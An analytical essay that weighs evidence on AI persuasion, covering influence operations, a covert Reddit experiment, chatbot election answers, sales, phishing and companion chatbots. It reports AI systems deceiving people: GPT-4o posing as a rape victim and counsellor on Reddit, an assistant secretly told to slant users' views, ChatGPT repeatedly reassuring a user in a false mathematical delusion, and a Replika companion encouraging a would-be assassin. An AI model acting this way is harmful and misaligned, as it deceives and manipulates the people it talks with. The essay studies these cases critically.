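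The accounts showed several signs of coordination. After a damaging newspaper story about Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, six accounts made the same point about the company's newest chips in nearly the same words. One account posted the same reply three times in eight minutes. X listed about 80% of the accounts as American but warned that the location might be inaccurate for nearly all of those, which suggests that the users were hiding it. The investigators trace the network to an Israeli influence operation that claims to have closed down. Nvidia told them it had only recently learned of the accounts and had been unable to identify who was behind them.

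Many of the posts made no argument. One account answered a post by the House committee on China with "Peabrains", and another called Senator Elizabeth Warren "pure evil". Dozens of accounts replied more than 100 times in total to Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official who argues for export controls. Whether people or AI wrote them, these replies differ from the messages the experimenters tested. Their purpose may have been to wear down critics or to make officials think the public sided with Nvidia, and either could work without persuading anyone that chip exports are a good idea.

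Tadepalli doubts that the sockpuppets changed anybody's mind. That is a reasonable guess, but nobody appears to have measured their effect, and it would be very hard to do now. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* reports that more than 80 human influencers were probably also paid to promote articles favourable to the AI industry over the past year or more, including defences of chip sales to China. If opinion on export controls did move, the influencers are a more likely cause than the sockpuppets because they had real followers.

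### The covert experiment on Reddit

In one well-known case, AI accounts seem to have changed the minds of people who hadn't signed up for a study. Researchers at the University of Zurich had GPT-4o comment through anonymous accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Users weren't told that some commenters were machines. Posters on the forum had for years awarded a "delta" to any commenter who changed their view, and the researchers used these awards to measure success.

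Linch says the AI accounts ranked at about the 98th percentile of real users and contrasts this with an internal OpenAI test. In that test, contractors rated GPT-4o's written arguments for the same kind of forum, and the model ranked at about the 78th percentile. On a bell curve, these ranks are about 2.1 and 0.8 standard deviations above average, so the model did about 1.3 standard deviations better when arguing with real posters. This gap is only a rough estimate because the two tests used different measures and different human comparison groups.

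A percentile also shows only rank, not how persuasive an account is. If most comments never earn a delta, an account could rank near the top while failing most of the time. The researchers compared the AI with the forum's users, many of whom were probably not trying very hard, which is a lower standard than champion debaters offered cash prizes.

The AI also used false identities, posing as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor who specialised in abuse, and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Readers may defer to someone who seems to speak from experience, so some of the deltas could be a response to the invented lives rather than the arguments. The evidence on this is mixed. Chen and colleagues' chatbot was no more persuasive when it posed as a Texas teacher. Linch thinks the deceptions make the experiment more realistic, since people who use AI to manipulate others won't follow research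 ethics either.

People condemned the study for much the same reasons. The forum's users had come to argue with other people, never consented to an experiment, and in some cases responded sincerely to invented accounts of trauma. After the backlash, the researchers abandoned the study without publishing it.

The Reddit experiment counts in most respects as AI persuasion in ordinary life, since nobody recruited or paid the posters, they were using a site they had chosen, and they thought they were talking to people. This contradicts Tadepalli's heading that there is "no evidence of AI persuasion in the wild", but not his explanation, because people who post on r/ChangeMyView have asked for counter-arguments and will read them, so the AI didn't have to win their attention. The result probably wouldn't carry over to people who are just scrolling, given how little stealth persuasion achieved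 in the eight-week field experiment.

### What the failures leave out

Everything known about influence operations comes from the ones that somebody caught. Suppose a share $q$ of all operations really do persuade people, and that investigators detect those with probability $d_E$ and the ineffective ones with probability $d_I$. Then

$$\text{share of detected operations that are effective} = \frac{q\,d_E}{q\,d_E + (1-q)\,d_I}.$$

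If one operation in ten is effective, and investigators catch 20% of the effective ones and 80% of the ineffective ones, only 2.7% of the operations they find will be effective. The chance that five detected operations are all failures is then 87%. If investigators caught both kinds equally often, the chance would still be 59%. So five failures out of five is roughly what we should expect even if a fair number of operations work.

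Those detection rates are invented, but investigators may catch clumsy operations more easily, since the clues they publish are often the operators' mistakes. The Burke Institute's website called Germany's traffic-light coalition "the Svetofor coalition", after the Russian for traffic light, and one of the related Telegram channels promised "a totally unhackneyed perspective on hazzy". The Nvidia accounts repeated each other. An operator who had a good model rewrite everything in natural English, differently for each account, would leave fewer such clues.

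AI companies can also inspect only activity on their own systems. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that operators may use several models at different stages of their work. TechNadu's *CopyCop Expands Russian Disinformation Campaigns with 300 New Fake Websites in 2025* describes a Russian network that security researchers think writes its articles with modified models on its own servers, likely based on Meta's Llama 3. Running models this way requires no account that an AI company could ban. The Chinese law enforcement effort likewise emphasised running Chinese open-weight models locally.

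Detection can also be slow. DFRLab's *Inauthentic X accounts targeted American and Canadian politicians amid student protests* (December 2024) reported more accounts tied to STOIC's websites half a year after OpenAI and Meta had acted against the firm. PRISONBREAK had been active for about nine months when Citizen Lab exposed it, and the Nvidia network had been posting about chips for a year.

Low engagement is a separate problem for the essay's inference because, like the campaign chatbots' low reply rates, it mostly reflects reach. A new account with no followers would get little attention even for a brilliant argument. A post can also influence people who never react to it, and attempts to measure sentiment from comments miss those people, as Nimmo points out.

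Personal impressions are the weakest part of the case. Tadepalli asks whether anyone has changed their mind because a no-name account posted a "Claudish one-liner", a line in the recognisable style of Anthropic's Claude. But a reader who notices the style already knows the account is a bot. If a bot that didn't sound like Claude persuaded the same reader, they would remember its argument, if at all, as a good point that somebody made. The posters on r/ChangeMyView who awarded deltas to GPT-4o would presumably have answered no to Tadepalli's question, because they didn't know that a bot had persuaded them.

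### Could a large effect stay hidden?

The best reply on Tadepalli's behalf is that these objections explain only how small effects could go unnoticed. An operation can't persuade millions of people unless its content reaches millions, and content that popular attracts journalists, researchers and the platforms' own investigators. Nimmo observes that operations seldom stay in Category Three, because reporters tend to notice a story once it spreads on several platforms.

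A rough calculation supports the reply. Suppose a post changes the mind of one viewer in a hundred, which is generous for something people scroll past. A post with 50,000 views, about what PRISONBREAK's more popular posts might have had, would then persuade 500 people. Moving opinion by one percentage point among 260 million American adults means persuading 2.6 million of them, which would take 5,200 such posts, each reaching entirely different people. Somebody would very likely notice an operation of that size.

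OpenAI's investigators could also read about activity that took place outside ChatGPT, because the Chinese operators pasted their internal reports into it. Such reports are written to impress a superior, so if one of these groups had found a way to shift American opinion, the reports would be a natural place to boast about it.

A large effect could escape notice if it went in the same direction as a real trend. The campaign about data centres used an existing complaint about electricity prices. If Americans turn against data centres over the next few years, most of them will have their own reasons, and no poll could identify the people a fake account persuaded. But an operation needs an audience to persuade anyone, and the data centre campaign OpenAI found had almost none.

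The reply is much less convincing for operations that need only a small audience. The first Chinese group also had ChatGPT write messages encouraging a single YouTuber, a former Chinese police officer, to speak about American policy failures. The messages were written in the voices of invented immigrants, workers, students and mothers. If the YouTuber had agreed, a real person would have made the video for a real audience, and the group would have needed only a few private messages to bring it about.

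## Chatbots people consult, fundraising, sales and fraud

Campaign texts and fake accounts have to get people's attention, but someone who asks ChatGPT about a ballot measure or types a question into a shop's chat window is already paying attention. That removes most of the difficulty of reaching people. Tadepalli barely discusses these cases, and some, such as sales and fraud, fall outside the essay's stated scope. But they help show what an AI can do once it has people's attention.

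### Asking a chatbot about the election

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a survey of 2,140 American adults from late September 2026. Of those surveyed, 21% had used AI, or planned to, to learn about a candidate or an issue on the ballot, 12% to find out how to vote, and 10% to decide who to vote for. Among roughly 260 million American adults, 10% is about 26 million people, although some of them only planned to ask and some won't have voted.

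Another survey's figure was twice as high. *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026) cites a National Conference on Citizenship poll in which two in five Americans said they had used AI to look up election information. That seems too high for chatbots alone. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026) gives Pew figures showing that about half of adults use chatbots and 42% of those users search for information with them, which is about 21% of all adults. Some people in the higher poll may have counted the AI summaries that appear above ordinary search results.

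Few chatbot conversations are about politics. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* quotes Anthropic's analysis of 250,000 American conversations with Claude in the last week of September. About 0.51% concerned elections or voting, and in about 0.01%, or 25 conversations, the user asked for a voting recommendation. This is consistent with the survey. If one user in ten asks for advice once in 200 conversations, such requests make up 0.05% of all conversations, and the rate probably rose as the election got closer.

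#### Wrong answers

The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good ran the largest test of chatbots' election answers. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) describes more than 150,000 answers from seven AI products about 63 close races. In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were inaccurate or outdated, and 5.9% could have made someone miss a deadline, show up on the wrong day or skip a required step. About a third of Claude's answers to how-to-vote questions contained a mistake or old information, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. According to McQue, Anthropic told NPR that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, but the nonprofit said it got comparable results on the web version.

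Other tests used different standards and found more errors. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) reports a study in which nearly a third of answers about voting were incomplete or outdated. Schaul and Duncan had six chatbots write more than 3,000 voter guides for addresses across the country. ChatGPT included a Missouri Senate race that wasn't on the ballot.

If the 12% of adults who turn to AI for voting instructions each asked one question, about 1.8 million people would get a potentially harmful answer at a 5.9% rate. Many would check it elsewhere, and the nonprofit took its questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions, which may not match what people ask chatbots. A wrong deadline can stop someone from voting without changing their opinion of any candidate, and it doesn't obviously favor any party. These errors are harmful, but they aren't the persuasion Tadepalli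 was looking for and wouldn't produce the late swing he expected.

### Whether a chatbot's slant rubs off on its users

A chatbot can influence politics in at least three ways without a campaign contacting a voter. Its training may give it an unintended political lean. The company that runs it may secretly instruct it to favour one side. Or a campaign may try to get its material into the sources the chatbot uses.

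The best-known experiment on unintended slant is *Hidden Persuaders* by Potter, Lai and colleagues (2024). They had 935 registered American voters talk about the presidential candidates with models that had no instruction to persuade. Over five exchanges, the Democratic nominee's lead among these voters grew from 0.7 to 4.6 points. The change was large for such a short conversation, but it was measured by comparing the same voters before and after, so it includes any other effect of talking about politics for a few minutes. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), the revised version of their paper on the contest with experts, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues cite this experiment and a newer study as evidence that ordinary exchanges with chatbots can shift political views.

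Experiments that randomise a chatbot's slant give cleaner evidence. Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *Biased LLMs Can Influence Political Decision-Making*, assigned 299 Democrats and Republicans to a liberal, conservative or neutral model. People moved toward the model's side even when it opposed their own. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), 336 people talked to chatbots that argued from a political stance. The chatbots shifted attitudes overall, but some participants with extreme views seemed to become more entrenched. Because the researchers told these chatbots to persuade, the study belongs with the campaign experiments and is weak evidence about accidental slant.

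The field experiment on stealth persuasion included a larger test of slanted answers. During its warm-up period, the researchers paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot. The chatbot gave a random half of them a more positive view of social media and the rest a balanced account of its pros and cons. The slant moved opinions by 0.168 standard deviations, and the effect was still 0.101 three weeks later. So the effect of a slant can last for weeks when people discuss the topic, but here too the researchers had added the slant deliberately.

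#### Eight weeks with a biased assistant

The main experiment tested what happens when people choose their own topics. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla built an assistant much like ChatGPT and recruited 3,160 registered voters to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly gave some participants a version with secret instructions to argue against each person's existing view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. The chatbot was to raise the subject in passing, at most once per relevant conversation, and only where it fitted naturally.

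The researchers chose basic income because it should come up easily in conversations about jobs, money or AI, and because few Americans have firm views on it. But after five weeks, only a third of the treated participants had encountered the subject. The researchers then added an economics news story and suggested conversation topics to everyone's home screen. By the end, 60% had seen at least one mention, even though participants were paid to hold at least ten conversations a week.

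After eight weeks, attitudes had moved by 0.034 standard deviations, or 0.05 points on a five-point scale. A single open conversation about basic income, held with a separate group at the end, moved them by 0.36. If the proposal had been on the ballot, the secret campaign would have changed support for it by about 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21.

Many people never received the message, so the researchers also estimated the effect on those who did:

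$$\text{effect on people reached} = \frac{\text{effect of assignment}}{\text{rise in share reached}} = \frac{0.034}{0.51} \approx 0.07.$$

This is still only a fifth of the open conversation's effect, so rarity isn't the whole explanation. The sentences about basic income in a stealth conversation totaled a median of 54 words, compared with 212 words from the chatbot in the open one.

Timing also explains part of the tenfold difference, because people rated basic income minutes after the open conversation but often days or weeks after a stealth one. Among participants whose conversations offered an opening for the subject in the last 24 hours, the estimated effect on those reached rises to 0.14, about two fifths of the open conversation's effect. The researchers warn against reading this as causal, since people's choice of topics determined who was in that group. If the open conversation's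 effect fades at the usual rate, it would also be much smaller a month later.

The experiment mostly supports Tadepalli. These people were using the chatbot anyway and trusted it a little more than they trusted AI in general, but it barely persuaded them. Treated users were also slightly more likely to call the chatbot biased and less willing to keep using it or recommend it. A company could push harder, but users would probably notice sooner. The experimenters cite a May 2025 episode in which Grok, xAI's chatbot, brought up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about baseball.

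A small effect on every user can still add up to a lot of people. One percentage point is 10,000 people per million users, whereas the texting campaign in the worked example gained about 128 votes per million people texted. The comparison favours the stealth chatbot, because the 10,000 are supporters of a policy rather than votes for a candidate, and the confidence interval for the one-point effect runs from −1.6 to 3.7. The researchers would also expect a smaller effect on a more polarised issue. But a company whose chatbot reaches all its users might get a meaningful result from an effect too small to help a texting campaign with a 1.7% reply rate.

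An accidental lean could have a similar reach, with no secret instruction for anyone to discover. Tadepalli's polling test would also fail to detect it, because the polls would already include most of the effect of a chatbot that people had consulted all year.

#### Influencing what the chatbot reads

Campaigns have started to take an interest in the sources chatbots cite. In Gardner's data, campaign websites made up only 4.6% of the citations in chatbots' answers, compared with 17% for local and regional news. But in October the chatbots cited campaign sites about two and a half times as often as all social media combined, because citations of social media had fallen sharply.

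The wording of the question also affects which sources chatbots cite. When the researchers asked about common attacks on Democratic candidates, reference sites such as Wikipedia dropped from 18% of citations to 4%, while local news rose to 31% and partisan outlets rose to only 8.3%. A campaign that spreads an attack widely enough that voters ask chatbots about it may therefore also change which sources the chatbots cite. Citation counts don't show whether any voter changed their mind. Such influence falls within Tadepalli's subject, since it is political and works by communicating information, but his evidence from ads, texts and fake accounts wouldn't detect it.

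### Selling, fundraising and collecting debts

Businesses have much better evidence than campaigns because they can randomise their customers and measure the money they bring in. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) analyses seven randomised field experiments at a large international online retailer. In *Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026), the maker of the sales chatbot Javo reports a trial with 14.8 million visitors to 100 websites. *How Good Is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares AI and human callers chasing late payments for a Chinese consumer lender.

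| Use of AI | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot answering shoppers' questions (Fang and colleagues) | A notice that no one was available | Sales up 16.3% |
| Search translation and product descriptions (Fang and colleagues) | Basic translation; the existing descriptions, if any | Sales up about 2–3% |
| Advertising text (Fang and colleagues) | Text written by people | As low as no detectable gain |
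| Javo on 100 websites (Tannenbaum) | No sales agent | Revenue per visitor up 10.0% |
| Javo on 20 websites (Tannenbaum) | The sites' own sales staff | 11.26% of engaged visitors bought, against 11.20% |
| Debt collection calls (Choi and colleagues) | Human callers | AI substantially less effective |

AI raised sales most where shoppers would otherwise have had no help. The retailer's chatbot served people who had asked a question before buying, while the control group got an automatic message that customer service was unavailable. The result shows that answering questions raises sales, but not that an AI sells better than a person would. The gain is also small in dollars, since average spending in the experiment was $1.86 per shopper and a 16.3% increase comes to roughly 27 cents for each person who asked. Across the four uses that raised sales, Fang and colleagues estimate a gain of about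 $5 per customer per year.

The results don't show how much of this was persuasion. A shopper who already wanted a jacket, for example, may buy it after learning that it comes in their size. Most of the gain came from more people buying rather than from each buyer spending more, and return rates and ratings didn't get worse, so the AI doesn't seem to have talked people into purchases they regretted.

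Tannenbaum's 10% is the most interesting figure for Tadepalli's argument because it averages over every visitor, including those who ignored the chatbot, and so already accounts for reach. The confidence interval runs from 5.1% to 14.9%. However, the company that sells Javo wrote the paper and has a strong incentive to publish a good result.

Javo only matched human sales staff, but it did so at 1.8% of the cost per conversation. Its advantage over them was therefore cost, whereas the AI in the contest with debaters was more persuasive than the humans. The share of engaged visitors who bought was also 21.6% higher with Javo than with a frontier model that had the same interface and tools. Javo's developers had trained it on 4.6 million commercial conversations, so general-purpose models probably have room to improve at selling. But "engaged" visitors are those who chose to talk, and the two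 chatbots may have attracted different people.

The debt collection study is the clearest case of AI doing worse than humans at getting people to pay. Choi and colleagues used a randomised experiment and a comparison of borrowers on either side of a cut-off. When humans took over the calls six days after the missed payment, much of the gap in repayment closed. But a year later, borrowers whose first calls came from AI had still repaid 1% less of the original late payment than those called only by humans, and they were more likely to miss later payments. The researchers suspect that borrowers feel less bound by a promise to a machine.

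The calls predate the models that beat the debaters, so a newer voice model might do better. But a better argument might not fix the problem, because the borrower usually knows they owe the money, and a caller who can make 37 factual claims about it has little advantage. On these calls, people have to do something costly for someone they may feel accountable to, and the text experiments on opinions hardly test that.

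The fundraising experiment provides causal evidence, but it wasn't a field test. The AI did better than canvassers when paid participants were dividing a £1 bonus, whereas most charities want strangers to commit to giving every month.

This evidence contradicts Tadepalli's broader statement that persuasion in a study doesn't translate into the real world, but not the essay itself, which doesn't cover commerce. In shops, persuasion led to gains of between a few per cent and about 16%, among people who had come to buy something.

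### Fraud

Fraudsters need far fewer successes than campaigns do. A candidate who persuades one voter in a million has wasted the money, but a criminal can make a living that way. If a message costs $c$ to send and a victim loses $L$ on average, the fraud breaks even when the share of recipients who fall for it is

$$\text{break-even rate} = \frac{c}{L}.$$

The FBI's annual report on internet crime for 2025 gives an idea of $L$. It lists more than 22,000 complaints that involved AI, with losses of about $893 million, or roughly $40,000 per complaint. If each message costs a cent, and ignoring other costs, a scam that takes $40,000 from each victim breaks even with one victim per four million messages.

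Those are the best official figures, but they're a poor measure of how much fraud AI causes. They make up about 4% of the nearly $21 billion in losses reported that year. Victims often can't tell whether AI wrote the message, which would make the count too low, but the criminals might have stolen much of the same money without AI. The total also mixes different methods. In 2024 the engineering firm Arup lost about $25 million after an employee joined a video call with AI-generated fakes of colleagues. The criminals didn't need a persuasive argument because the employee believed the instructions came from the firm's management.

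Experiments can isolate what AI adds to a scam email. Phishing uses deceptive messages to get people to click a harmful link or give away information, and spear phishing tailors the message to one person. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), Heiding, Lermen and colleagues divided 101 people into four groups and recorded who clicked. The click rates were 12% for generic spam, 54% for emails by human experts, 54% for emails that an AI researched and wrote on its own, and 56% when a person helped the AI.

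The AI matched the experts but didn't beat them. With about 25 people in each group, the true rate could easily be 35% or 70% instead of 54%, though the difference from ordinary spam is too large to be luck. The participants may also have been less suspicious than usual because they had agreed to take part in research. In a 2025 test that Reuters ran with Heiding, about 11% of 108 older volunteers clicked on AI-written phishing emails. Getting someone to click a link is also much easier than getting $40,000 from them.

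This evidence shows that AI-written messages cause people to click, but not that they cause losses. Fraud is also outside Tadepalli's scope, but it contradicts any general claim that AI-written messages don't work on people who never asked for them. The main change for criminals may be that fraud gets cheaper, because an AI can research thousands of targets at once, while a human expert has to research each one individually.

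### Companion chatbots and false beliefs

All the experiments described so far involve short conversations, or at most a few weeks with an assistant, but some people talk to the same chatbot for hours a day. The main evidence that this can lead to strange beliefs is a series of individual cases.

In one case that the *New York Times* documented in 2025, Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter from near Toronto, spent about 300 hours over three weeks talking to ChatGPT and came to believe that he had discovered a revolutionary mathematical theory. He repeatedly asked the chatbot whether it was all real, and it kept reassuring him. He finally stopped believing it after getting a second opinion from another chatbot, Google's Gemini. In an earlier case, Jaswant Singh Chail broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow in 2021, intending to kill the Queen. He had exchanged more than 5,000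 messages with an AI companion on the app Replika, which had encouraged him. He seems to have had the plan before he started talking to the companion, and he was psychotic, so the chatbot may have strengthened a belief he already had.

Individual cases can show that something happens but not how often. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that about 0.15%, or about 1.2 million, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. OpenAI warned that such conversations are hard to measure because they are so rare.

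The first figure doesn't show how many people ChatGPT made ill. Schizophrenia alone affects about one person in 300 worldwide (0.33%), so a service with 800 million users would have many with psychotic symptoms even if it never harmed anyone. To measure ChatGPT's effect, a researcher would need to know how many of these users would have become ill anyway.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma and colleagues (2026) analysed about 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that the AI might be distorting users' view of reality, their values or their actions. Fewer than one in a thousand conversations were severe cases, but the rate was higher in conversations about personal matters such as relationships. Users also tended to rate the worrying conversations more favourably, so a company that trains its model on users' approval might make the problem worse without meaning to. The study measured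 the potential for harm in the transcripts, not whether users came away with false beliefs.

The causal evidence that AI can produce false beliefs comes only from short conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment, led by Thomas Costello, in which language models persuaded people to believe conspiracy theories. No ethics board would let researchers try to induce delusions in randomly chosen participants over several weeks, so the evidence on severe cases will probably remain observational. A company could still learn a good deal by randomly giving some users a version of its chatbot that disagrees more readily or suggests a break after several hours, then comparing how often the two groups show signs of delusion.

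These cases fall outside the essay's scope and are far too rare to swing an election. They matter more for Tadepalli's other opening worry, that an AI could convince people to act on its behalf. That would take only a few people who trusted it completely, and Brooks came to trust a chatbot without any plan on the chatbot's part to use him.

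## Why the effects may be missing, and whether that will last

Tadepalli thinks the experiments test persuasion in conditions that make it unusually easy. Participants volunteer their attention, and he infers from their willingness to take part that they don't hold their views very strongly. They treat the AI as a trusted source by default, and they let it write long, coherent paragraphs.

### Testing the essay's explanation

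The claim about attention has the best support. Only about 1–2% of people reply when a campaign's chatbot texts them, and the experiments begin after that step. The contest with experts therefore didn't test canvassers on what may be the hardest part of their job, because software connected them with people who had already agreed to talk. Canvassers might be better than AI at getting a stranger to listen. A campaign could test this cheaply by having people write half of its opening texts and a model write the other half. Detecting a rise in replies from 1.7% to 2.0% would take about 32,000 texts of each kind.

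The claim about weakly held views is shakier. People who join an online panel have agreed to answer surveys for money, and researchers then choose the topic, so taking part reveals little about how strongly someone feels about, say, the monarchy. The choice of topics is a better reason to expect weakly held views. In the contest, the debaters picked the issues they expected to argue most persuasively. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* used universal basic income partly because few Americans have settled views on it.

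Initial disagreement didn't stop the AI from persuading people. Hackenburg and colleagues found that its lead over human persuaders was 8.7 points at the 25th percentile of initial agreement and 3.7 points at the 75th, though they caution that people who already agreed had less room to change. Among people who initially opposed a stance, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to the various groups of humans.

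But people can disagree with something without caring about it much. Someone who rates a higher pension age at 20 out of 100 may never have thought about it. Knowledge is a slightly better sign of a settled view, and the AI's lead was a little smaller among people who knew more about the issue (5.4 points, against 7.0 among those who knew less). The best evidence that firm views are harder to change is still the American election experiment, in which likely Trump voters moved only 3.9 points. Simon argues that changing an existing view is even harder than getting someone's attention, which fits opinions of Donald Trump much better than opinions of the pension age.

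Trust in AI can't explain much of the AI's lead over the experts, because nobody told participants which partners were machines. Participants seem to have believed whatever their partner told them, human or not. Their sense that their partner had lied or made things up barely correlated (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate. False claims may be challenged more often in ordinary life. Nobody else can object in a private chat, but a stranger can post a correction under a false claim on X.

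The length of the AI's replies clearly matters, since its lead over humans vanished when the researchers held it to human length and speed. But even then, it moved people by nearly 10 points. Short messages can therefore explain why an AI might do no better than a person on social media, but not why neither seems to persuade anybody there, so the essay has to rely on attention to explain that.

### Why people argue less with a machine

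*From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) suggests that AI has another advantage in experiments. Tomaino and a co-author, Jung, had participants discuss matters of opinion, such as whether morning or evening exercise is better. They told some participants that their partner was a person and others that it was an AI. A language model wrote the replies in both cases and always argued against the participant's initial view, so the groups differed only in what they believed about their partner.

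People who thought they were talking to an AI argued less and changed their minds more. They used fewer words like "but" and "however" and gave fewer reasons for their own position. Arguing tends to harden an opinion, because each rebuttal makes a person come up with another reason for what they already think.

Participants seem to have held back because they saw no point in arguing. In pilot studies, people rated AI as harder to persuade than humans, and many said that it had no real opinions or that its position was hard-coded. Tomaino reports that participants argued more when researchers either told them the AI could change its mind or asked them to persuade it. The AI's advantage shrank in both cases. It disappeared when participants received a one-way message and couldn't reply, whether the sender was an AI or a human.

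This differs somewhat from the trust that Tadepalli describes, because a person can stop arguing with a chatbot without thinking it knows better. The finding still supports his wider point, because the advantage depends on conditions that are often missing outside a study. A fake account that poses as a person loses this advantage, a post or an ad is a one-way message, and people who join a political thread usually want to change someone's mind. A chatbot that says it is an AI and talks to one voter at a time might keep the advantage, though people may be quicker to defend their views on immigration than on morning workouts.

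The same mechanism could have helped the AIs in the contest with experts, even though participants had to guess who was who. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the AIs' long, rapid messages left people less opportunity to evaluate the claims and argue back. But the AIs' effect didn't fade faster than the humans', as it should have if this explanation were right, since attitudes that people form without much thought tend to fade sooner. After five to ten months, the AIs had kept about a seventh of their original effect, while the humans' had shrunk from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to detect.

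### The rival explanations

There are several possible explanations besides the essay's, and some could be true at the same time. They lead to different predictions, including about whether a more capable AI would make any difference.

| Explanation | Best evidence | What it predicts | Would better AI remove the barrier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few people read or reply | Reply rates of 1–2% for campaign chatbots | Much larger effects where people already want to talk | Partly, if it learns to attract attention |
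| Messages are short | AI's lead vanished at human length and speed | AI ties with people on social media and wins in long chats | Probably not, since readers set the limit |
| Few use AI for persuasion, or they use it badly | Few campaigns used chatbots in 2026 | Bigger effects by 2028, even with today's models | Partly, but time and practice may do as much |
| AI companies restrict it | ChatGPT refused to plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister | Operators who run their own models do better | Yes, if the better models are free to download |
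| Opposing persuasion cancels out | Both parties can buy the same chatbots | Voters switch in both directions while the totals barely move | Only if one side has a better AI |
| Effects fade | About a seventh of the effect remained after 5–10 months | Effects soon after contact and little later | Unclear |
| Effects exist but nobody measures them | Small effects appear only in large randomised trials | More field experiments find small effects | No, but better measurement would |

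Low adoption is the hardest of these to rule out. Linch (2026), in *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, observes that people in persuasion-heavy industries seem to use language models about as much as other white-collar workers do. Software engineers use them far more. Linch takes the ordinary level of use as a sign that AI isn't yet at a professional level in most of these jobs, since we would expect very high uptake if it were. That is reasonable, but uptake may also be slow because people in these jobs can't tell whether the tool is any good, even if it is. A programmer can run the code and see within minutes whether it works, while a campaign manager may never find out which message won a vote.

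Company restrictions look like the weakest explanation. They stop some requests, but operators can download and run open-weight models without anyone's permission, and nobody has found that those who do so persuade more people. Training a model specifically to persuade is harder without transcripts labeled with how much each person's views changed. The UK AI Security Institute has a policy of not sharing transcripts with third parties, partly because, according to Hackenburg and colleagues, labeled ones could be used to train such models. But a large campaign could collect its own data with a chatbot and a follow-up survey.

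If chatbots had won over many Democrats and many Republicans late in the midterm campaign, the effects could have cancelled out in the totals, but surveys would have shown supporters of both parties switching sides. Polling from mid-October to the election found very few doing so. Large cancelling effects late in the race are therefore unlikely, although the surveys would miss voters switching in opposite directions within the same group. Even with equal access to AI, the contest might not stay even. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that if both sides rely on the same few models, the companies that build them could tip the contest by deciding which positions their models will argue for.

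Fading ought to be solvable by talking to people more often, but the arithmetic depends on how the effect fades. Suppose each conversation moves someone by $E$ points, a share $r$ of the accumulated effect survives to the next conversation, and the effects simply add up. After many conversations the total settles at

$$\frac{E}{1-r}.$$

If $E$ is 10 points and 40% of the effect survives each month, roughly as in the *Science* experiments, monthly conversations would hold people about 17 points from where they started just after each chat and about 7 points just before the next. However, an effect that lost 60% every month would be almost zero after ten months, and the AIs' effect was still 1.9 points, so the loss seems to slow down and leave a small lasting effect. We don't know whether these lasting effects add up over many conversations. In the eight-week experiment, seven weekly surveys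 showed no sign of a growing effect, but the messages were much weaker than a full conversation.

### What the eight-week experiment can separate

That experiment is the best single test of the rival explanations because it compared covert and open persuasion on the same issue with people from the same pool. The tenfold gap between the two effects can be split up roughly as

$$\frac{0.36}{0.034} \approx \frac{1}{0.51} \times \frac{0.14}{0.07} \times \frac{0.36}{0.14} \approx 2 \times 2 \times 2.6.$$

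Many participants never received the message, which halved the average effect. The delay between message and survey seems to have halved it again, judging by the participants who had an opening for the subject in the last day. The remaining factor of 2.6 probably arises because a passing mention persuades less than a sustained argument, though the split between this factor and the delay is a rough estimate.

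Opposing chatbots, restrictive company policies and incompetent campaign staff can't explain any of this gap, because the experiment had none of them. The researchers tested their instructions extensively before the launch, yet the chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4% of the treated group's conversations. They had also picked a subject that the chatbot would have many chances to raise. On their platform, economic problems came up in 1.8% of conversations and everyday questions of money and work in 4.5%, compared with 0.04% for abortion.

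For campaign texts, by contrast, the main problem is reach. If 1.7% of people reply and 15% of those stay, low reach alone shrinks the average effect by a factor of about 400, far more than anything else does. Tadepalli's subtitle, that AIs can't make you listen, therefore explains the case of texts from strangers well, but only partly explains the case of an assistant that people open every day.

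The researchers also checked whether more exposure led to more persuasion. They replayed each participant's earlier conversations to predict how many openings that person would offer. The third of participants with the most predicted openings went on to have 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, against 0.78 for the third with the fewest, but they were no more persuaded. The experiment was too small to show whether extra mentions have no effect or persuasion is proportional to the number of mentions. If it were proportional, the effect should rise by about 0.01 standard deviations for each standard deviation of predicted exposure, and the confidence interval, which runs from −0.045 to 0.038, includes both that value and zero.

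A company that wanted a larger effect could push harder, at the risk of losing customers. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla gave the opening messages from covert conversations to a chatbot instructed to persuade openly, then scored its replies with a model trained to predict what users like. The openly persuasive replies scored 0.41 standard deviations lower. People also saw the open chat as far more biased and far more of an attempt to persuade them, but it still changed their minds. So noticing the attempt does little to protect someone who stays in the conversation, but it matters because a user who notices can leave.

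### Would better AI get past the barriers?

Hackenburg and colleagues list several barriers to AI persuasion. Platforms may demand more proof that an account belongs to a person. People might come to dismiss arguments they recognise as AI-written, although labelling messages as AI-generated hasn't made them less persuasive so far. In mass persuasion, a message's reach can matter more than its quality, because exposure varies far more between pieces of content than persuasiveness does. They add that limited attention and existing attitudes have always restricted lasting change in public opinion, and that AI does not obviously remove either constraint.

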